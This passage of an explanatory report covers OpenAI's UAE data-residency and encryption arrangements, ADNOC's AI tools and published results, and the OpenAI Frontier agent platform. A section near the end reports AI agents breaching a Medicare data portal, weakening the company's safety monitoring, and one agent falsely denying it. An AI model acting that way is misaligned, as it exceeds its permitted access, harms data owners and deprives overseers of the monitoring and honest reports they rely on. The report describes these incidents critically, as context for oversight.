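Other information may leave the UAE in any case, including account details, usage statistics, billing information and technical support requests. The templates that customers write to set the format of the model's answers may also leave. A template for import applications might reveal which facts officials check, but not the facts about any one importer. OpenAI has not explained in its public terms whether support staff outside the UAE can view stored content.

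When a request is sent to one of OpenAI's American or European addresses, OpenAI commits to decrypting it inside the chosen region. It makes no such commitment for its UAE address, so a request could be decrypted abroad before reaching chips in Abu Dhabi.

To run its models on chips in the UAE, OpenAI must keep a copy of each model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, in the country. Customers receive only the model's answers, but anyone who copied the weights could run the model without OpenAI, so they are among the most valuable things in the building. The Biden administration had planned to require licences for sending the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, two days before the unveiling of the campus.

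The models available in the UAE have been older than those available elsewhere. In August 2026 customers there had only GPT-5.2. By late October OpenAI had added GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna to ChatGPT there, so the food-import pilot could have been using a newer model than GPT-5.2 when the parties signed in November, though the government has not named the model. By the end of November ChatGPT customers in the UAE had the whole GPT-5.6 family, while American and European customers could use GPT-6 models with regional guarantees.

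A more serious gap for ADNOC is that, at the end of November, neither of ChatGPT's built-in agent products (workspace agents and the personal agents called Dots) worked with UAE inference residency. ADNOC has bought agents that it says will run on in-country infrastructure. The standard ChatGPT service would not be enough for this, but ADNOC could build the agents through the API or get a separate arrangement from OpenAI and G42.

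### Who holds the keys, and whose law applies

By default OpenAI manages the encryption of stored data. A customer can instead choose to control the master key, using a service that OpenAI calls Enterprise Key Management. It works in four steps:

1. OpenAI creates a data key and uses it to encrypt the customer's files and conversations.
2. The customer's key system locks that data key with the master key, which never enters OpenAI's systems.
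3. OpenAI stores the locked data key beside the encrypted data.
4. To read the data, OpenAI asks the customer's system to unlock the data key.

The customer can withdraw the master key at any time. OpenAI keeps unlocked data keys in memory to save time, so withdrawal usually takes effect within an hour rather than immediately, according to OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*. After that, nobody can read the stored data, and if the customer has permanently lost the key, the data cannot be recovered.

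This lets the customer shut OpenAI out, but it does not hide the data from OpenAI during normal use, because OpenAI has to decrypt a document before its model can work on it. The customer's key system must also connect through one of the American companies Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle, although the master key can be kept elsewhere. Neither ADNOC nor the Abu Dhabi government has said whether it holds its own keys.

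Both Emirati and American law can apply to data held under these arrangements. The UAE has authority over the computers because they are on its territory, and over the customers because they operate there. The United States has authority over OpenAI. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American investigators with a valid warrant can require an American communications or cloud company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad.

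OpenAI could hand over only data that it has kept and can decrypt. In May 2025 a judge in New York, hearing The New York Times' copyright case, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise accounts or to API customers with Zero Data Retention. An Abu Dhabi ministry worried about foreign courts may get more protection from these settings than from the location of the chips.

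When the service began, Farouk El Hamzawi, OpenAI's head of enterprise for the region, promised customers "greater control over where AI workloads are executed", according to tbreak. This promise covers only location and does not give Abu Dhabi sole legal control of the data.

### Iran's threat to the site

The 2026 war also made the location a military problem. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted.

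In April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. The video included a map of the supposed site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had targeted during the war.

Reuters reported no damage to Stargate UAE itself. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al Eqtisadiah, reported that builders kept working on the campus after the companies took measures to protect them at the height of the war. In June, two months after the video, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase should still open before the end of the year.

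The war has affected the later phases more. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising them. Four of them expected the authorities to replace the single 26-square-kilometre campus with a network of data centres around the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. They also planned to add air defences, including interceptors and electronic jamming. Stargate UAE itself would go ahead with some extra protection. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or the timetable.

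G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continuously reviewed the details for security and resilience. OpenAI reported "good progress". Neither company denied Reuters' report that the later phases might change.

In-country inference makes such attacks harder to cope with. A cloud company can normally move work to another country when a data centre fails, but not for a customer that insists on processing in the UAE. Spreading the campus across several sites inside the country would partly restore that option, which is a good reason to do it even if each building costs more.

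### Surveillance and dependence on one supplier

Critics also worry about what Emirati authorities might do with the technology. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is the UAE's national security adviser. In December 2019 The New York Times reported, citing American officials, that the UAE government was using a popular messaging app called ToTok to spy on its users. Reporters traced the app to companies connected with G42. Apple and Google removed it from their stores. One of ToTok's founders denied the allegation, and the UAE's telecoms regulator said the country's laws prohibit unlawful interception.

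ToTok is a reason for caution about G42, but not evidence that anyone has used OpenAI's models for surveillance. Altman said the November agreements rested on "a shared commitment to safety, accessibility and responsible innovation", a general assurance that the rules for API customers in the UAE make difficult to check. The settings that keep confidential prompts out of OpenAI's logs also remove much of the evidence OpenAI would use to detect abuse. OpenAI makes customers with these settings responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, so a security agency would largely be policing itself. OpenAI can withdraw the settings in severe cases, but it first needs some reason to suspect a problem.

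The other long-term concern is dependence. Abu Dhabi owns or finances the buildings, but OpenAI controls the models and decides when newer ones reach the country, and the US government decides whether the chips can be exported. A dispute with either could interrupt services the emirate had come to rely on.

"Infrastructure is destiny," Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said at a forum in Malaysia in May 2025. He cited the UAE as the first example of a programme that would help countries determine their own future in AI, and argued that most countries cannot afford to build competitors to the leading models (Fortune, 2025). For them, the realistic alternative to local data centres may be to use the same American models from data centres abroad, with even less control.

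That argument is weaker for the UAE than for most countries, because it has the money to develop its own models. G42 and MBZUAI helped to create Jais, and another Abu Dhabi institute makes the Falcon models. These are less capable than OpenAI's best, but they give the emirate a fallback. In a dispute, ADNOC and the government could switch to them with some loss of quality if their new systems can work with several models, but they would have to rebuild much of the software if they had designed it closely around OpenAI's agents.

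## AI at ADNOC before the OpenAI deal

ADNOC had years of experience with AI before it signed with OpenAI. Many of its tools predict faults or control machinery, which does not require a language model like GPT. Since 2017 the company has run two centres that rely heavily on data and AI. Staff follow operations across the business at Panorama and study Abu Dhabi's underground oil and gas at Thamama. In 2023 the company was using more than 30 AI tools, according to ADNOC (2024). These included SMARTi, which searches camera images for safety hazards, and Emission X, which predicts sources of emissions up to five years ahead so that operators can prevent them.

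In its review of 2025, ADNOC counted 200 AI "use cases" and 40,000 employees with AI skills. One tool can have several uses, so the number of AI tools may have grown less than sevenfold in two years.

Many of the tools come from AIQ, an Abu Dhabi company that ADNOC and G42 set up in 2020. ADNOC owned 60 per cent and G42 the rest until 2024, when Presight, G42's data analysis company, agreed to take 51 per cent, leaving ADNOC with 49. The deal valued AIQ at $1.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI company Presight takes majority stake in tech venture AIQ* (2024). That valuation came from a share swap between partners, with no outside bid. ADNOC gave up 11 per cent of AIQ and received 4 per cent of Presight from G42, according to Gulf News' *ADNOC, G42 and Presight reveal new AIQ ownership structure*.

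Under the same deal, Sultan Al Jaber, ADNOC's chief executive, became AIQ's chairman. ADNOC is also AIQ's largest customer. Such ties are common in joint ventures, but they make ADNOC's purchases weak evidence that other oil companies would want the same products. They also give both companies a reason to publicise good results.

### ENERGYai and the $340 million contract

ADNOC and AIQ launched ENERGYai, AIQ's programme to build AI agents for ADNOC, at ADIPEC in November 2024, two years before the OpenAI agreement. In an announcement published by Zawya, they said the agents would analyse seismic surveys, save energy and monitor industrial processes in real time. They also planned to include OpenAI models, but did not say which tasks those models would perform. G42 and Microsoft helped develop the system. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure, so ADNOC probably expected to get them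 that way.

ENERGYai combines a language model with agents trained for particular jobs. Engineers can ask questions and receive findings in ordinary language, while the agents analyse the technical data.

AIQ first tested the system in a 90-day trial, using data from more than 15 per cent of ADNOC's wells. The trial may not have used any OpenAI technology. In a statement on Zawya, the companies said the language model had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but they did not name the model. OpenAI had not published the size of its commercial models, whereas Meta's Llama family and G42's Jais family each included a 70-billion-parameter model.

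In March 2025 AIQ announced a three-year, $340 million contract to install ENERGYai and related tools across ADNOC's upstream business, which finds and produces oil and gas. Oil Review Middle East's *AIQ wins US$360mn ADNOC contract for agentic AI deployment* reported that the work covered more than 28 producing fields. Its headline gives the wrong sum, but its text gives the right one. The contract averages about $113 million a year, roughly 0.4 per cent of ADNOC's planned annual investment between 2026 and 2030. The price of ENERGYai alone is unknown because the contract includes other tools. If the three years began with the announcement, the contract had about 16 months left when ADNOC signed with OpenAI.

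The rollout started later than planned. After the trial, the companies expected to finish a first version, with five agents for underground work, in the first half of 2025. In August, World Oil's *SLB, AIQ to deploy agentic AI across ADNOC’s subsurface operations* (2025) said deployment would start in the last quarter of the year. ADNOC later wrote in its review of 2025 that deployment had begun that year, but didn't name the agents or fields.

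At the launch of ENERGYai, ADNOC and AIQ forecast that the system would cut development planning from one or two years to weeks by analysing many scenarios in parallel. Field planning is also the first job ADNOC intends to give OpenAI's agents. The results announced after the 90-day trial covered seismic work, monitoring of reservoirs and wells, and data quality, but not development planning. An earlier AIQ product, AR360, displays reservoirs and helps engineers plan how to develop them. ADNOC credited it with shorter planning times in March 2024.

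### Reading seismic surveys

A seismic survey works somewhat like an ultrasound scan. Crews send vibrations into the ground, and sensors record the echoes from layers of rock. Computers turn the recordings into a three-dimensional image. Geologists then trace the boundaries between layers and the faults where rock has broken and shifted, because these can trap oil or divide a reservoir into compartments.

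ENERGYai's seismic agent speeds up this last step, interpretation. It takes in the survey data and produces an analysis of the rock that engineers can ask questions about in ordinary language. Geologists can use the analysis to build a computer model of the reservoir and decide where to drill. They have good reason to check it first, because a misplaced fault in the model could lead them to drill an expensive well in the wrong location.

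### Controlling wells automatically

RoboWell adjusts gas-lift wells without waiting for an engineer. In these wells, a compressor forces gas underground to help lift oil and water to the surface. The gas makes the column of fluid lighter, which lowers the pressure at the bottom and lets more oil flow in from the rock. Too little gas leaves the column heavy, but too much creates friction in the pipe and wastes compressed gas that other wells could use. The best amount changes as the reservoir does. *Using Autonomous Control to Maintain Gas Lift Well Flowing Bottomhole Pressure* (Gao, 2022) described the compressors, valves and pipes as one interdependent system, which makes the adjustment difficult.

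RoboWell continuously receives measurements from the field and adjusts equipment such as flow valves. It aims to maximize production within set operating and safety limits, according to Halliburton (2023), the American oilfield services company that helped introduce it. The software acts on its own conclusions, so those limits are the main protection against a bad decision.

ADNOC first used RoboWell in 2023 at North East Bab, an onshore field. In 2024 it added ten wells at Nasr, a field 130 kilometres offshore, and planned to extend the system to more than 300 others that year. In its sustainability report for 2024, ADNOC described the Nasr deployment as the world's first offshore use of such technology.

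### Predicting equipment failure

Neuron 5 checks compressors, valves and generators for early signs of trouble, using data from sensors on the equipment, including pressure, temperature and vibration readings. Software of this kind usually learns each machine's normal pattern of readings and flags departures from it. For example, if a compressor starts to vibrate more under the same load, a bearing may be wearing out. Neuron 5 predicts which machines need maintenance so that staff can schedule repairs before a breakdown.

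ADNOC's Thamama centre and AIQ developed Neuron 5 with AVEVA, a British industrial software company. ADNOC first used the system on hundreds of machines at North East Bab and a gas compression plant at Taweelah, and ADNOC (2024) announced plans to extend it to thousands more at all its facilities.

### Microsoft, SLB and other suppliers

Apart from its work on ENERGYai, Microsoft has published two reports with ADNOC on AI and energy in general, both titled *Powering Possible*. ADNOC says the second, from 2025, drew on a survey of leaders in energy, technology and finance.

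SLB, the oilfield services company formerly called Schlumberger, has a larger part in daily operations. In August 2025 it agreed to design new ENERGYai agents with AIQ for geology, seismic exploration and reservoir modelling. Three months later ADNOC and SLB launched AiPSO, a production management system they built with Cognite, an industrial data company. AiPSO collects live data from wells and processing plants and helps engineers find problems and adjust output. It was running at eight fields at launch, and ADNOC (2025) planned to have it at all 25 of its onshore and offshore fields by 2027.

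By August 2026 ADNOC and SLB were also using AI to help engineers supervise more than 120 drilling rigs from a central operations centre, as The National's *Adnoc and SLB to use AI to cut workload across 120 rigs* (2026) reported. The software uses drilling data to flag possible problems, and the engineers decide what to do.

ADNOC has several suppliers, even for closely related jobs. Before Neuron 5, it signed a ten-year agreement with the American company Honeywell for software that predicts equipment stoppages, according to JPT's *ADNOC, Honeywell Team on Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance Project*. In November 2025, AIQ agreed to install Cantilever, software from the American inspection company Gecko Robotics, across ADNOC's gas business. Gecko and ADNOC signed two more agreements the same day, on training and on wider use of robots and AI, according to Inspectioneering (2025).

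### What the published results show

All the results in the table come from ADNOC, AIQ or SLB. Trade publications repeated many of them, but no outside body appears to have checked them.

| Tool | Published result | Basis | Earlier level published | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENERGYai, seismic agent | Interpretation 10 times faster and 70% more precise | Test on data from two fields | None | World Oil |
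| ENERGYai, planning | Development plans in weeks | Forecast made before the trial | One to two years | Zawya |
| RoboWell | Up to 30% "optimization" of lift gas; operating efficiency up to 5% higher | Use in the field, with no method given | None | ADNOC |
| Neuron 5 | 50% fewer unplanned shutdowns; 20% longer between planned maintenance | Potential estimated from a pilot | None | ADNOC |
| AiPSO | Wells diagnosed and adjusted in minutes; complex tasks up to 10 times faster | Claimed at launch, with no method given | "Days" for the wells, none for the tasks | ADNOC |
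| Drilling operations centre | 30–40% less engineering effort | No method given | None | The National |
| All AI tools in 2023 | $500 million in value | No method given | None | ADNOC |

The seismic result has the clearest origin, but it comes from a test environment. Oil & Gas Online (2025) called the figures "early indications", which was more cautious than most of the coverage. A tenfold increase in speed would cut three months of interpretation to about nine days. That fits Al Jaber's prediction at the 2024 launch that ENERGYai would "speed up seismic surveys from months to days", quoted in Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Works With Microsoft on AI Push in Energy Industry* (2024), but faster interpretation would not shorten the fieldwork. By March 2025, Arabian Business' *AIQ secures $340mn contract to deploy agentic AI across ADNOC operations* described the reduction from months to days as proven,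 although the agents had yet to begin work across ADNOC's fields.

The 70 per cent improvement is harder to interpret. ADNOC and AIQ first called it a gain in accuracy, and AIQ and SLB later called it a gain in precision. In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of all judgements that are correct, while precision means the share of features marked by the software that are really there. If the score rose by 70 per cent of its earlier value, it must have started below 59 per cent, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent. If errors fell by 70 per cent, the starting score could have been much higher. Without the starting score, readers cannot tell whether the agent outperformed a good geologist or only a poor earlier program.

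RoboWell has been in use longer, so its results could be more reliable, but "up to 30%" describes the best case, not the average well. According to ADNOC, AIQ's chief executive at the time already gave that figure when RoboWell was introduced at Nasr. It probably came from the onshore wells, though ADNOC later presented it alongside the offshore project. An article in JPT then omitted "up to" and reported a reduction of about 30%.

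The idea of letting software adjust lift gas has support from elsewhere. JPT's *Gas Lift Optimization in the Permian Uses Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence* describes an automated system that an operator used on more than 1,300 wells in the Permian Basin, the largest American oil region. The system tested each well at several gas injection rates, which showed directly how the well's output responded. Similar results from RoboWell's wells would make ADNOC's claim much easier to judge.

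In August 2024 ADNOC reported that Neuron 5 could halve unplanned shutdowns. In November 2025 Al Jaber told ADIPEC that the company's AI uses were helping to cut them by half, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi’s Adnoc Uses AI to Reduce Unplanned Shutdowns by Half* (2025). ADNOC may have achieved its forecast, but it gave no number of shutdowns before or after, and no dates for the comparison. The starting point matters because ADNOC was already using other software to predict failures, and halving the shutdowns that remained would be more impressive than halving those at a plant with no such software.

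ADNOC claimed that the drilling centre cut the work per rig by 30 to 40 per cent and that the same engineers could support two to three times as many rigs. The first figure would allow them to supervise only about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many, and doubling the number would require a cut of half. The two claims may refer to different tasks.

The $500 million is the broadest claim and the least informative, because ADNOC did not explain whether "value" meant extra sales, lower costs or both, or whether it had subtracted the cost of the tools. In the same announcement, it credited AI with avoiding up to 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2022 and 2023, equal to taking 200,000 petrol cars off the road. That is 5 tonnes per car, about what an American car emits in one year, so if the saving covers two years, the equivalent is closer to 100,000 cars.

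JPT reported that ADNOC has also credited digital tools with raising capacity at its offshore SARB field by 25 per cent, to 140,000 barrels a day. The tools include two AIQ programs that process data from rigs and wells. The implied baseline is 112,000 barrels a day, but the 25 per cent figure does not separate the effect of AI from the effects of other digital equipment, any new wells and ordinary engineering work.

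The tools may still work, since ADNOC keeps extending them to more fields and would have little reason to let software control wells if production suffered. But the published evidence is too thin to predict how much OpenAI's agents could add.

### AIQ's own platform for agents

In June 2026 AIQ began a campaign to sell its products abroad, with American oil companies as the first priority. Its chief executive, Dennis Jol, described the products as "model-agnostic", meaning they can work with any of the main AI platforms. He also said AIQ had cut some ADNOC projects from weeks to hours, but Semafor's *AI energy firm born out of ADNOC and G42 eyes US* (2026) does not identify those projects.

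By October AIQ was testing Genesis, an operating system that runs large numbers of agents across an energy company without depending on a single supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Jol told Warner (2026), in *AI firm AIQ pilots new tools for oil patch*, that the Iran war had turned AIQ's technology from a useful extra into a crucial source of live information on drilling, production and facilities. This is AIQ's assessment of a product it sells, though a company rerouting exports and restarting production would plausibly need such information more than usual.

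A month later ADNOC chose OpenAI Frontier, which overlaps in purpose with Genesis. AIQ was not a signatory. G42 can benefit whichever product ADNOC uses more, because it is Presight's parent and OpenAI's partner in the new agreement. ADNOC could limit its dependence on OpenAI by running OpenAI's models through Genesis.

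## OpenAI Frontier, the agent platform launched in February 2026

OpenAI launched Frontier, the agent platform that ADNOC chose, on 5 February 2026, almost nine months before the parties signed. At the launch, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said that when she ran the grocery delivery company Instacart, her staff spent months connecting AI tools from separate vendors. Even then, she said, the tools could not work with one another (Fortune, 2026).

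Frontier combines OpenAI's models with software that gives them access to a company's data and an environment to work in, limits what they can access and records their actions. Employees can use the agents through ChatGPT, OpenAI's Atlas browser or the programs they already have. The agents can come from OpenAI, the customer's own developers or other vendors, according to the launch post (OpenAI, 2026).

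### Connecting agents to data and software

Large companies keep their records in many separate systems. A sales database may list a customer by account number, while the support desk lists the same person by email address. An agent that cannot match the two will miss some of that customer's records. Frontier connects databases, customer records, support tickets and internal applications, and adds what OpenAI calls a "semantic layer", a shared description of what the information means and how it fits together. According to VentureBeat, the layer also standardises the rules for how agents find information and get permission to see it.

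Customers can leave their data where it is and connect it to Frontier through open standards. The agents can open files, run code and use other programs on customers' own computers, in their cloud accounts or on machines that OpenAI runs. Even when an agent runs on a customer's own server, some data may leave that server if the model runs elsewhere.

### Identities, permissions and handovers

Each agent on Frontier has its own identity, much like an employee's account. According to OpenAI's product page, administrators can use this identity to restrict the agent to the systems and actions its task requires. For example, an agent that answers questions about invoices could be allowed to read them but not pay them. These restrictions limit the damage a bad decision can do, but an agent with permission to issue refunds can still refund the wrong person. Separate identities also make it possible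 to tell an agent's actions from an employee's.

OpenAI has published little about how agents on Frontier pass work to one another. Its general developer documentation is more specific and probably a fair guide, since OpenAI told VentureBeat that Frontier would not replace its existing tools for building agents. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two arrangements. In a handoff, one agent gives a specialist full control of the conversation. In the other, a manager agent stays in charge, gives specialists limited jobs and writes the final answer itself. OpenAI advises developers to start with a single agent, because each extra one brings more instructions to write and more approvals to handle.

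A model can also divide a large task by itself. In a feature OpenAI was still testing, a main agent creates subagents, which can message one another, and combines their results. The subagents share the main agent's model and tools. Dividing the work this way can save time, but unlike giving agents separate identities, it does not limit what each one can access.

### A cancelled order, from request to approval

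One of OpenAI's own examples, in OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), is an agent that resolves a customer's problem by reading the customer's record, checking company policy and filing an update. The developer documentation supplies the details of the approval step. Put together, a request to cancel an order could proceed like this:

1. A customer asks to cancel an order and get a refund. A first agent reads the message and hands the case to a refund agent.
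2. The refund agent looks up the order and the refund policy, using only the records its identity allows it to see.
3. It concludes that the policy permits a refund and tries to use the cancellation tool. The developer has marked that tool as requiring approval, so the software holds the action, records a request and saves the agent's progress.
4. An employee examines the proposed cancellation and approves or rejects it. This can happen hours later.
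5. The agent resumes from the saved point. If the employee has approved, the software cancels the order and the agent writes to the customer.

The approval in step 3 works only if the developer has marked the right tool. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, automatic checks on incoming requests run only for the first agent in a chain, and those on finished answers run only for the last. In this example, a check on the customer's message would not examine what the first agent passed to the refund agent. OpenAI therefore recommends putting a check next to any tool that changes something.

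### Logs, tests and improvement

Frontier logs agents' actions in detail, so staff can trace a bad refund to the step where it went wrong. Dashboards show how often agents succeed, how accurate they are and how long they take. People can also judge an agent's work on individual tasks. A screenshot in *Management for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows ratings for a task beside a typed note of approval.

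The agents are supposed to improve in two ways. They store memories of past work and use them as context for new tasks, without retraining the model. Managers can also use the test results to see which instructions or tools need changing. Both methods depend on good feedback. If reviewers approve refunds without reading them, the scores will rise and the agent will keep making the same mistakes.

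### Early customers and their results

OpenAI named HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber among the first companies to adopt Frontier. It said that BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile had piloted "Frontier's approach", which may not mean the finished product. Some of these companies have other business with OpenAI. Oracle and Cisco are partners in Stargate UAE, and the Spanish bank BBVA later invested in an OpenAI subsidiary that installs AI systems for customers.

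HP's use of Frontier is the best documented. The company began testing the platform in February and announced in June that it would extend it across its global operations. According to CIO Dive, a joint statement described HP as one of the first enterprises to adopt Frontier at scale. Much of the work was still to come. OpenAI (2026) wrote that Frontier would help HP build a self-service system for the more than 100,000 partners worldwide who use its online portal, and that HP was exploring how agents could investigate crashes and Wi-Fi faults on computers.

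| Customer | Published result | What produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company that tests hardware | Finding the cause of a failed test took minutes, down from about four hours | AI agents, with help from OpenAI's engineers |
| Unnamed manufacturer | Production planning took one day, down from six weeks | AI agents, before Frontier's launch |
| Unnamed energy producer | Output up to 5% higher, worth more than a billion in extra revenue | AI agents, before Frontier's launch |
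| HP, one engineer | 122 proposed code changes across 43 projects "in a matter of weeks" | OpenAI models |
| HP, security staff | About 82 hours of work a week saved | ChatGPT |

All of these figures come from OpenAI or its customers, and none separates Frontier's effect from that of the models. OpenAI calls HP's 82 hours, roughly the working week of two full-time employees, a "directional estimate". The hardware result is the easiest to interpret because it has a baseline, but OpenAI did not report how often the agents identified the right cause, and an engineer who gets a wrong answer in three minutes may still need the original four hours to find the right one.

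The energy producer must be large. If 5 per cent more output brought in over a billion, its earlier sales were at least 20 billion in the same currency. On its product page, OpenAI also mentions an energy customer that predicts damage from natural disasters. These examples show that ADNOC was not the first energy company to use OpenAI's agents or models in its main business. They don't disprove ADNOC's claim to be the first energy company on Frontier, because OpenAI has not tied either one to the platform.

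### What changed between February and November 2026

Frontier opened to a limited set of customers, and OpenAI promised wider access within months. OpenAI's models improved considerably in that time. Its main general model at the launch was GPT-5.2, and in September it released GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* then announced two cheaper versions. Astra can operate browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, so developers don't have to build a connection to each one, according to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026). This could help companies with old software that has no other way to connect. It also makes permissions more important, since an agent working through a normal user's account may be able to do anything that user can. OpenAI's product page does not list the models available on Frontier, and ADNOC's choice may be narrower because newer models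 have reached the UAE late.

On 27 February, OpenAI made Amazon Web Services (AWS) the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier (OpenAI, 2026). VentureBeat reported that customers who buy directly from OpenAI get a version that runs on Microsoft's Azure, while those who buy through AWS get one that runs on AWS. G42 is due to provide the computing for ADNOC's agents, and the parties have not explained how that fits either option.

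In September OpenAI released a separate service for developers, the Agents API, which keeps agents working for days at a time and saves their progress. The chief technology officer of Ciridae, a customer, said in OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) that the company raised its score on an internal test from 0.71 to 0.85 with the service, but the announcement did not describe the test. At its release the service did not support Zero Data Retention and offered data residency only in the United States, according to OpenAI's documentation, so an Abu Dhabi customer that needed local storage could not have used it.

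The largest change was in how many people were available to install the agents. OpenAI had offered customers "forward deployed engineers" from the start. These engineers work inside the customer's organisation, connect the models to its systems and tell OpenAI's researchers what the models do badly. In May, OpenAI moved much of this work into a new subsidiary, the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion from OpenAI and 19 investment and consulting firms (OpenAI, 2026). It also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 such engineers and specialists. A second acquisition, of the applied AI firm Northslope, took the total into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

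The Deployment Company's engineers usually begin by looking for where AI could be most valuable. They choose a few processes with the customer's managers, then build, test and install the agents on site. In July OpenAI added a more standard product for voice and chat agents in customer support and sales, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unveils Product to Hone AI Voice and Chat Agents* (2026).

Four consulting firms also have multi-year partnerships to help customers adopt Frontier. McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group advise managers on where to use agents and how to reorganise work around them. Accenture and Capgemini also connect the platform to customers' systems. McKinsey and Capgemini are investors in the Deployment Company, so both stand to gain if a customer who asks for their advice chooses Frontier.

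Liang (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers*, reported that all three companies were competing to hire deployment engineers because business customers were struggling to put AI to use. Such heavy spending on installation suggests that Frontier's software does not remove most of the work of connecting agents to a company.

### Rival platforms

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore is similar to Frontier, but lets customers choose models from several developers and use a different one for each task. When Frontier launched, OpenAI promised that it would accept other companies' agents but had not made clear whether it would accept their models. Tatyana Mamut, head of the agent-monitoring company Wayfound, told VentureBeat that customers were avoiding multi-year contracts because a better product might appear the next month. ADNOC signed for several years. Salesforce sells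 a platform for building agents around the customer records that many companies already keep with it, and Microsoft and Google have similar products tied to their office software. Microsoft has also given up its exclusive right to distribute OpenAI's models. AWS now offers those models and an agent service that it built with OpenAI, The Decoder reported, so a company can use OpenAI's technology without buying Frontier.

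### How reliably agents finish long tasks

Agents are more likely to fail at longer tasks because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is 0.99 to the power of *n*, or about 82 per cent for 20 steps and 37 per cent for 100. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so the only way to know how they perform is to test them on whole tasks.

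OpenAI's own test of professional work, GDPval, covers 44 occupations. Its tasks, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering design, take an experienced professional about seven hours on average. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the expert in 70.9 per cent of comparisons, and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, did so in 83 per cent.

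Agents scored much lower on a harder test. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), Vidgen and colleagues at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI, tested agents on 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The agents had to find relevant material among many files and use several programs. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24 per cent of the tasks on its first attempt, and GPT-5.2 came second.

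Within about two months, GPT-5.2 did well on one test of professional work and failed more than three quarters of another. The tests' designs probably explain the difference. In GDPval, the model gets the files it needs and has to produce a single piece of work, whereas *APEX-Agents* is closer to what a company wants from Frontier. Both results are old for this field, and the GPT-6 models would very likely score higher.

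More recent evidence comes from programming. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark unrelated to OpenAI Frontier. It grades the changes AI makes to a program by whether the program's maintainers would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in a comparison published in November by its developer, Anthropic. Programming is among the tasks AI does best, so agents in less familiar fields could need at least as much checking.

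Businesses nevertheless sent three times as many requests to large reasoning models as they had seven months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026). Use grew faster where GDPval scores had improved more. This suggests that customers notice better models, but it does not measure how often the work was right. None of these tests covers oil and gas field planning, so ADNOC will have to find out for itself how reliable the agents are.

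### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Some agents do more than their users asked. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In the most serious publicly known case involving a government, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

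On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

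We can't calculate a failure rate from the number of cases without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted. The number of cases may also be too low, since OpenAI can publish only the incidents it finds. The two monitoring cases still matter to any company that relies on logs to supervise its agents, because an agent with enough access could interfere with the logs.

In November OpenAI arranged for four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing the findings. This should help outsiders understand OpenAI's own controls better, but the assessors will not check how each customer has set up its agents.

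Customers have to do much of that themselves. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends limits on access to files, networks and identities, enforced regardless of what the agent decides, and a system that blocks risky actions when no reviewer responds in time. Its coding product, Codex, has an automatic reviewer for such actions, but customers' engineers must add one to agents they build with OpenAI's general developer tools.

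## ADNOC's agreement: planning oil fields and valuing crude with AI agents

ADNOC intends to use agents on Frontier to help decide how to develop its oil fields and what to do with the oil in them, which are two of its largest decisions. Under the agreement, OpenAI supplies its GPT models, ADNOC supplies industrial data and G42 supplies computing inside the UAE. Stanciuc reported that the agreement also covers training for ADNOC's employees and cybersecurity work through an OpenAI programme called Daybreak Blue. It runs for several years, with no published price or rollout date.

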